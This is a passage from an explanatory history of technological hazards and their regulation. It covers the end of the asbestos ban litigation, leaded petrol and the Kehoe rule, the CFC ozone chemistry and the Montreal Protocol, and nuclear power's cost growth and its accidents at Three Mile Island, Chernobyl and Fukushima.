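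In 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan that July (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Chemical industry associations still argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union, firefighters and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the court that had struck down the 1989 ban dismissed all the challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), Judge Engelhardt wrote that none of the challengers had properly shown a concrete injury, which American courts require to hear a case. The court did not decide whether the rule was sound, and the ban stands.

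The firefighters had cited data showing that they get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate. The workers' compensation lawyer Gelman (2026) writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the judges considered the firefighters' increased risk too speculative to count as an injury. That test is hard to meet for a disease with a 40-year latency, because by the time a person can prove the injury, it is too late to prevent it. Gelman adds that the ban does not deal with the asbestos already in American buildings.

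Elsewhere, mining continues, mostly in Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Brazil. Flanagan estimates world production in 2025 at 960,000 tonnes, compared with about 2 million tonnes around 2000. Kazan-Allen (2026), who campaigns for a worldwide ban, thinks the recent fall is not real. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* reports newer data showing that Russia still produces at its usual level, which was about 715,000 tonnes a year in the five years before 2024. Flanagan lists 310,000 tonnes for Russia in 2025. Using the higher Russian figure, world production would be nearly 1.4 million tonnes. Most asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. If the interval seen in Britain holds there, builders who cut those sheets today will be dying of mesothelioma in the 2070s.

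## Leaded petrol and CFCs: two products of one inventor

General Motors (GM) heard a warning about leaded petrol before it sold any, whereas asbestos had been on sale for about twenty years when a factory inspector first warned about its dust. Thomas Midgley, the GM engineer who developed the fuel, also led the work on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases made refrigerators much safer but later proved to destroy the ozone layer, a harm nobody could reasonably have predicted in 1928.

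### Warnings before the first sale

Early car engines "knocked" when fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power and damaged the engine. According to Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, Midgley announced in December 1921 that traces of lead stopped the knocking. Less than a teaspoon of the additive, tetraethyl lead, treated a gallon of fuel. It let carmakers build engines that went further on the same fuel, a large benefit when many experts thought oil would soon run out.

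Doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the brain. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this danger, since lead accumulates in the body from tiny daily doses. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley replied that GM had thought about it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began in Ohio in February 1923.

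GM also had an alternative. In October 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the blend. Alcohol was a practical fuel, and motorists in France and Britain used such blends between the wars, though it would probably have cost more and caused supply problems. A blend had to be at least a tenth alcohol, while less than a thousandth of tetraethyl lead was enough, and GM could not patent alcohol as it could the use of lead. Kovarik notes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the critics of leaded petrol insisted that alternatives existed but never said what they were, so the argument went unresolved at the time.

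GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive, comment on and approve the results before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part because he wanted an unbiased study first.

In late October 1924 a worker named Ernest Oelgert began hallucinating at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey and died within days. Four of his colleagues also died, and 35 more had severe symptoms. At least six workers died at two other sites, one of which the men called "the house of butterflies" because poisoned workers saw imaginary insects. Midgley, who had recently recovered from lead poisoning himself, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to try to show that it was harmless. The Bureau of Mines then published its finding that exhaust from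 leaded petrol posed no danger to the public. Leading medical scientists replied that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

### A one-day conference and a seven-month study

New York banned the fuel, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while Cumming held a one-day conference in Washington. An Ethyl executive called the additive a "gift of God". Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and government noticed.

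The conference asked seven independent experts to report, if possible by January. Their investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including 77 who drove on leaded petrol and 57 who worked with it in garages. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found no good grounds for a ban if the government regulated the fuel's sale. They also warned that longer use might cause slow, less obvious disease and urged the government to keep studying the question.

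The investigators saw no clear lead poisoning in the 134 men who drove on or handled the new fuel. By the rule of three, that excludes only harms that affect more than about 1 person in 45. None of the men had used leaded petrol for much more than two years, and the study included no children. The committee understood these limits, and its advice was defensible if someone carried out the follow-up studies, but nobody in government did. Sales resumed in 1926, and by the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead. In 1959 the Public Health Service let Ethyl raise the lead content by a third, although its advisers regretted that the studies recommended in 1926 had never been done.

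The government could have allowed sales in a few cities while it measured lead in street dust and in residents' blood every year or two. This staged deployment would have cost little and tested Clark's warning directly.

### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom Ethyl made its medical adviser in 1925, handled the follow-up. At the conference, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he argued that people should discard so valuable a product only because of facts, not opinions. He promised that the industry would stop selling it at once if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. The *Kehoe rule*, the principle behind this promise, is that a useful product may stay on sale without limits until someone proves it harmful.

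The rule has some merit, because critics can imagine a hazard in almost anything and a society that acted on every fear would lose a great deal. But it works only if somebody with the money and access to find harm is looking for it. For about forty years, nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the lead, oil and car industries funded. American drug law has instead required manufacturers to show that new drugs are safe since 1938.

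In experiments lasting months or years, Kehoe fed volunteers measured amounts of lead and found that they excreted more as they took in more. He also found lead in farmers in remote Mexican villages, who had hardly any contact with cars. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the body, that people could cope with it, and that poisoning began only above about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). But the villagers ate from pottery with a lead glaze, so their lead levels were not evidence of a natural level. Kehoe also counted as harm only illness that a doctor could recognise, but in 1943 two Boston doctors reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school.

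### Patterson and Needleman

In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, used lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, but stray lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and then measured lead in the sea. Surface water held far more than deep water, which suggested that most of the surface lead had arrived recently. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had judged lead levels normal by comparing exposed people with other exposed people.

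Four years later Patterson's group melted ice from Greenland and found that lead had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, fastest after 1940. No company controlled the ice or the ocean, so nobody could refuse Patterson the data, whereas Selikoff had needed a union's records to study asbestos workers. But the oil industry did stop funding Patterson's research.

The measurements showed that people had absorbed lead, but not that it had hurt them. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, looked for harm in children who seemed healthy. A blood test shows only recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he collected the milk teeth of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 he reported that 58 children with high tooth lead scored on average about 4.5 IQ points lower than 100 children with low lead, after he adjusted for factors such as the mother's intelligence. Teachers,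 who did not know the lead levels, also rated children with more lead as more distractible.

The sample was small, and poorer children often have both more lead and lower scores, so critics could reasonably doubt the result. Two psychologists later accused Needleman of misconduct, but a university hearing cleared him. Better evidence came from studies that followed children from birth. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven of them, with 1,333 children, and found that IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, but by only another 1.9 points as it rose from 10 to 20. IQ therefore fell fastest at levels far below Kehoe's threshold.

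No parent or doctor could have noticed a loss of four IQ points in one child, who might score 98 instead of 102. But if a country's average IQ falls from 100 to 96 and the spread stays the same, the share of people scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. Researchers need about 220 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in average IQ.

### The phase-out

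The United States began removing lead from petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had chosen as their way to cut other pollutants under the Clean Air Act of 1970. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer had a stake in lead. Most new cars from 1975 onwards needed unleaded fuel. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol on health grounds. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. It ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm, which ended the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol in American law.

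Between 1976 and 1980, while the lead used in petrol fell by about half, a national survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, much more than official forecasts had assumed. By 1988 to 1991 the average was 2.8 µg/dL. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and the European Union banned it in 2000. More than a hundred countries still sold it in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, over 98 years after the first sale.

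In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated the total harm by using national surveys to relate lead in petrol to lead in blood, projecting that relation back to the 1940s, and applying the IQ losses found in children. They calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average, and that those born in the late 1960s had lost about 5.9. The backward projection is uncertain. Manufacturers also removed lead solder from food cans in the same years as refiners removed lead from petrol, so the estimate may include some of the cans' effect, though even a third of the estimated loss would be very large.

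The United Nations also often says that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. This figure comes from a 2011 study that largely extended American estimates to the rest of the world, and it is much less certain than the IQ findings.

### A safer refrigerant

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks poisoned people in their kitchens. In 1928 GM asked Midgley for something better. He and his colleagues looked for a compound with a low boiling point that was neither flammable nor toxic, and within days they made dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated both properties to a meeting of chemists by inhaling the gas and exhaling it to put out a candle.

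This time the company tested for the hazards people knew about and correctly found that CFCs are very safe to be near. Their danger comes from the same stability that makes them safe, because nothing in the lower air breaks them down. Chemists in 1930 had only just worked out how sunlight makes ozone and knew nothing about what chlorine does to it. Nobody could detect the traces of CFCs in ordinary air until the British scientist James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument in the late 1950s. Adopting CFCs quickly in refrigerators was reasonable, and it saved lives.

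What happened after about 1960 is harder to excuse, because manufacturers were selling CFCs in spray cans by the hundred million and Lovelock's instrument already existed, so a chemist could have asked where the gas went. Lovelock measured CFCs over the Atlantic in 1971, found roughly as much as industry had ever released, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

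Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. They published their answer in June 1974. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs thin the layer as follows:

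1. CFC gas leaks from a can or refrigerator. It does not dissolve in rain or react with other gases, and over several years the winds carry it into the stratosphere.
2. High up, strong ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl.
3. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, which sunlight makes all the time, and the chlorine comes free: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

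Adding the last two steps gives O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine atom is not used up, so it can repeat the cycle. A single chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, but with more chlorine present the total amount of ozone settles at a lower level.

Chlorine destroys ozone much faster over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine in stable compounds reacts on the cloud particles and turns into Cl₂, which the first spring sunlight splits into atoms. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce there, but two ClO molecules can combine, and sunlight then frees both chlorine atoms. These reactions destroy much of the ozone within weeks.

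Molina and Rowland did not know about the cloud reactions. They predicted a slow loss of ozone, mostly high in the stratosphere and spread around the world.

### From a prediction to a treaty

In 1974 the loss of ozone had been calculated but not observed, and CFC makers disputed it. DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 anyway. Spray cans made up about half of American use, and butane or a simple pump could replace the CFCs in them. Refrigerators, which had no ready substitute, could go on using CFCs. The government in effect weighed each use separately, which doctors and shopkeepers had failed to do with X-rays.

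The US National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. World production of CFCs, which had dipped, rose again as makers of foam and solvents found uses for them. A government that relied on the latest estimate in 1984 would have seen less need to restrict CFCs.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station each October had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. A hundred units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. They had used an old ground-based instrument. NASA's satellite had recorded the same fall, but its software had flagged the very low readings as probable errors.

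Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The same day, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and recorded ozone falling sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. This decisive evidence reached the negotiators after they had signed. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Halving CFC production, as the treaty required in 1987, would still have let skin cancer cases double by 2100, according to a 1996 modelling study by Harry Slaper and colleagues in the Netherlands. With no restrictions, cases would have quadrupled. Under the stricter terms that governments adopted in 1992, they would rise by nearly 10% and peak around 2060, some sixty years after the ozone layer was at its thinnest. The treaty worked largely because its members had agreed to review the science regularly and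 tighten the limits. Richer countries stopped making CFCs for most uses in 1996, and poorer ones did so in 2010 with money from a common fund.

### Recovery and its loose ends

CFC-12 lasts about a century in the air, so nearly 60% of what escaped in 1974 is still there. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that, since about 2000, the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition's executive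 summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak deficit of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that it would have been up to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

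Monitoring has also exposed illegal CFC production. From around 2013, the air contained more CFC-11 than declared production could explain. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. If factories had put the illegal gas into insulating foam, which leaks for decades, the Antarctic ozone hole would recover about two years later than otherwise, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

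The Protocol's exemption for CFCs and similar substances used up in making other chemicals may matter more. Its drafters allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more escapes than that. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Delegates postponed a decision on the exemption at their 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

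The substitutes for CFCs also had a late-appearing hazard. Industry moved from CFCs to HCFCs, which deplete less ozone, and then to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs under the same treaty, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### Why CFCs went faster

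| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First binding US limit | 1973 | 1978 |
| End of legal sale or production worldwide, with minor exceptions | 2021 | 2010 |

The first limit on leaded petrol came 51 years after the warning, compared with four years for CFCs. The phase-out then took another 48 years for lead and 32 for CFCs. Most of the difference in total time comes from the decades before anyone regulated lead.

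The presence or absence of independent research best explains those decades. For forty years after the 1926 report, the only people measuring lead in the public worked for the companies selling it. The first limit came eight years after Patterson published, although the catalytic converter was also partly responsible. Molina and Rowland worked at a public university, and within a few years NASA and the National Academy were checking their calculations. Independent research was not enough by itself, since Doll and Wagner had published on asbestos by 1960 and Britain did not ban it until 1999.

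Who owned the substitute mattered more than whether one was available. Alcohol could replace lead in 1923, while refrigerators still had no commercial replacement for CFCs in 1987. But DuPont could expect to sell the new refrigerants, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. Ethyl depended on lead and would have gained nothing from alcohol. Availability does explain why spray cans were the first products to give up CFCs, since replacing them there was easy.

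Having few producers made CFCs easier to regulate but leaded petrol harder. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which kept negotiations manageable. Even fewer made tetraethyl lead, and Ethyl was its only American seller until the late 1940s, which gave it control of the research as well as the market. The last large producer, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, partly to keep their governments buying the additive.

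The ozone hole was a visible sign of harm and helped the treaty, but the American spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole. The hole very likely added urgency to the talks, although Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it had little influence because nobody could yet explain it. Leaded petrol also gave a visible sign of harm when workers died in 1924. Their deaths drew attention to the concentrated additive in factories, and once the companies had made the factories safer, the public considered the matter settled.

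The harms also fell in different places. Lead from car exhaust settles mostly near roads, so each country could decide for itself when to ban leaded petrol, and poorer ones did so late. CFCs thin the ozone layer whichever country releases them. That gave rich countries a reason to pay poorer ones to stop using CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

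The world was also lucky with CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have chosen bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Each bromine atom destroys far more ozone than a chlorine atom does. If sales had grown as fast, he said, the ozone hole could have opened over the whole world and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

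## Nuclear power: fast growth, accidents and the cost of stopping

Nuclear engineers knew their worst hazard before they sold any reactors, whereas nobody in 1930 could have foreseen that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. A power reactor holds a large store of radioactive material, and doctors had known since the early years of X-rays that radiation burns people and causes cancer. But the engineers lacked experience of running big plants. American utilities still ordered dozens of them in the 1960s, and after three accidents some countries turned away from nuclear power just as abruptly.

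### From small demonstration plants to giant ones

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety work in 1975. According to the NRC's own history, the AEC licensed plants in two steps because the technology was too new for general standards. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" of safety, and it settled the remaining questions before the plant ran. Officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

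In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced type of reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners approved construction three to one. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily have approved it, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor partly melted in October 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, but nobody was hurt.

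The early programme was cautious in scale, though, and was a form of staged deployment. The AEC and the utilities built small demonstration plants of several designs, some with federal money. By 1962 the country had 14 reactors running or under construction, none of which could yet compete with coal.

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, undercutting the makers of coal plants. The company expected to lose money on the deal but hoped it would attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up nearly half the generating capacity they bought. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 222 gigawatts ordered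 in the 12 years after the first private order, more than twice the country's nuclear capacity today.

Reactors also got larger. In the late 1960s manufacturers moved from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had operated a unit much above 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had approved the construction of 38 larger reactors, so their builders had begun work without any lessons from its operation. They had also learned little from its price, because the fixed-price deals hid what a plant really cost.

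Federal research money helped create the nuclear industry, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public accident insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would offer. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) blames government subsidies for the rush to build reactors. But the two manufacturers chose to sell below cost, and utilities were scaling up coal plants in the same way.

### Heat after shutdown

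A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called *decay heat*. Decay heat is about 6% of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so a day after shutdown its fuel gives off 12 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 20 tonnes of water an hour. If the cooling pumps fail or the cooling water leaks out, the fuel heats up. At about 1,200°C its metal casing reacts violently with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts.

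Engineers had relied on the containment, the thick building around the reactor, to hold even a melted core. But a bigger reactor has more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. At the Advisory Committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force on the problem in 1966, and the next year the task force accepted that a core might breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety in a severe accident depended mainly on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

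The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho but let the project fall behind schedule and moved some of the money to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real plant. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break as the original coolant and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only an early warning. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In June 1971 it issued provisional cooling rules, which would force some plants to run at lower power.

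The Idaho reactor finally ran a loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the emergency cooling worked better than the official models had assumed. The fear of its failure was exaggerated, but the AEC could have found that out much sooner if it had kept the test on schedule.

### Why costs rose

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by half while its caseload grew about sevenfold, so each regulator had nearly five times as much work. By 1970 a construction permit took more than 18 months, up from a year. New rules kept applying to plants that were already half built. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama set fire to a cable seal while checking for air leaks with a lit candle. According to the NRC, the fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC then wrote new fire rules, and other plants had to change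 their wiring and barriers to comply.

Nuclear plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice their builders' estimates, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, a summary of official figures by the anti-nuclear group WISE. In 2002 dollars and without interest, reactors begun in the 1960s cost about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in the early to mid-1970s cost about $4,000. Coal plants also became more expensive, partly because of pollution controls. But Multinational Monitor (1986) describes a study that found nuclear plants cost about as much to build as coal plants at the start of the 1970s and over 1.5 times as much by the end of the decade.

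The American nuclear boom ended before any famous accident. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that utilities had deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974, as demand for electricity weakened and inflation made it harder to raise money. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) cites many scholars who place the turning point in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

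The industry has often blamed regulation for rising construction costs. The NRC ordered a series of design changes during construction, as *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) notes, and each change could leave crews idle or make them redo finished work while interest mounted. But construction times varied widely under the same regulator. Florida Power & Light built the St Lucie 2 reactor in about six years from 1977, when many other utilities were taking ten or more. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising labour contributed over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings.

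Poor management explains some of the difference between plants. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes utilities that changed their contracts when a project went badly, which caused further delay while new firms learned the job. The analyst Charles Komanoff found that costs did fall with practice, by 7% each time a design and engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. A firm that went from one plant to eight would have cut its costs by about 20%, far too little to offset a rise from $1,500 to $4,000.

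Changing designs was probably the most damaging problem, because it made the other two worse. When a design is unfinished, the regulator has more to question, and each answer disrupts construction. Utilities had similar trouble with giant coal units whose designs they had extrapolated from smaller ones. Design changes also seem to have raised costs in France. A single state-owned buyer ordered French reactors in series, yet *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) cites an analysis in which they still became significantly more expensive per kilowatt over twenty years. French auditors later found a smaller increase, much of which came as France moved to larger and newer designs.

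### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, then stuck open. Coolant drained away, but the operators' main gauge showed the water level rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank it measured. Thinking they had too much water, the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised what was happening and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it had little decay heat, and the fuel was unharmed. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

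Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that made the reactor, saw the danger. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, Joe Kelly suggested in a memo of 1 November 1977 that the company warn its customers, but the department responsible for operator training dismissed the suggestion. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, the head of emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo, but the company still didn't tell its customers.

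On 28 March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a similar reactor running at nearly full power. Again, a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency pumps, and coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut the backup valve. About half the core melted, but the containment held.

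President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) concludes that Dunn's warning, written 13 months earlier, could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at the company's plants, and the company had not told its customers. In April 1978 an engineer at another utility raised a similar concern, and the company took nine months to reply. By Learned Hand's formula, the failure to warn customers was plain negligence, because a warning would have taken only a letter to a few utilities.

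A letter might still have gone unread. The Kemeny Commission found that at Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear training screened reports from other plants, summaries took months to reach the training department, and the department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

Little radiation escaped, and the commission's health experts expected it to cause less than one extra cancer death among the two million people living within 50 miles. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

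### How operators learned to share incidents

Within nine months of Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of faults from every plant, picks out the important ones and sends them to the other plants. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, also visit and grade each plant. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, called the utilities "hostages of each other", because a serious accident at one plant could close them all. This gave each utility a strong reason to want its competitors to be safe, whereas asbestos firms could hide evidence and keep selling for decades.

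The record since then is good. American plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in most years since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns have become rare. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* attributes the better performance to INPO and also to competition, which made reliable plants more profitable from the 1990s. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing incidents.

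Sharing information also has limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. Operators elsewhere had already reported cracks and leaks in similar lids, and the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test with the reactor at dangerously low power and several protections switched off. In that state the design was unstable, because more steam in the core increased its power. When the operators inserted the control rods to shut the reactor down, the rods' graphite tips briefly increased the power, and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no full containment, and it burned for ten days.

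Soviet engineers had seen the flaw in the control rods during tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. They told other plants of this type but had not corrected the rods by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous the rods were. As with Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, a competent organisation had evidence of the danger before the accident.

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion or shortly after, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. By 2015, doctors had diagnosed nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers in people from the affected regions who were under 18 at the time. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributes about a quarter of them to the accident. Few were fatal, because thyroid cancer is usually treatable.

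Other cancer deaths are impossible to count, because radiation adds a few cases to the many that would have occurred anyway. Scientists estimate them with the *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. In 2005 the World Health Organization and other UN bodies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Including less exposed residents of contaminated areas brings the figure to about 9,000. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the WHO's cancer agency estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. These figures differ mainly because they cover different populations. Greenpeace estimated 93,000 deaths, a figure few radiation scientists accept.

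### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the reactors shut down as designed, but a wave about 14 metres high flooded the emergency generators. With no power for the cooling pumps, decay heat melted the fuel in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions blew apart several buildings.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, also had warnings. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. The company asked for further study and built no new defences. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground and came through safely.

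Nobody died of radiation sickness from the Fukushima accident. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. UNSCEAR expects no detectable rise in cancer among the public. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model in 2012 to project about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

The evacuation killed many more. Around 160,000 people left their homes, and more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the move, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima prefecture has recorded about 2,300 deaths from the indirect effects of the disaster, mostly among old people. Some of those who died had lost their homes to the tsunami, so the evacuation did not cause every death. But neighbouring Miyagi prefecture, where the tsunami killed about six times as many people as in Fukushima,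 recorded only around 900 indirect deaths.

Philip Thomas and colleagues in Britain compared the cost of relocating people with the years of life it saved, and concluded in 2017 that relocating anyone around Fukushima was hard to justify. Ordering healthy people to leave was reasonable in the first days, when officials did not know how much radiation would escape. It was unreasonable to move frail patients without doctors or a destination, or to keep whole towns empty for years after measurements had shown low doses.

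### Deaths from coal, gas and nuclear power

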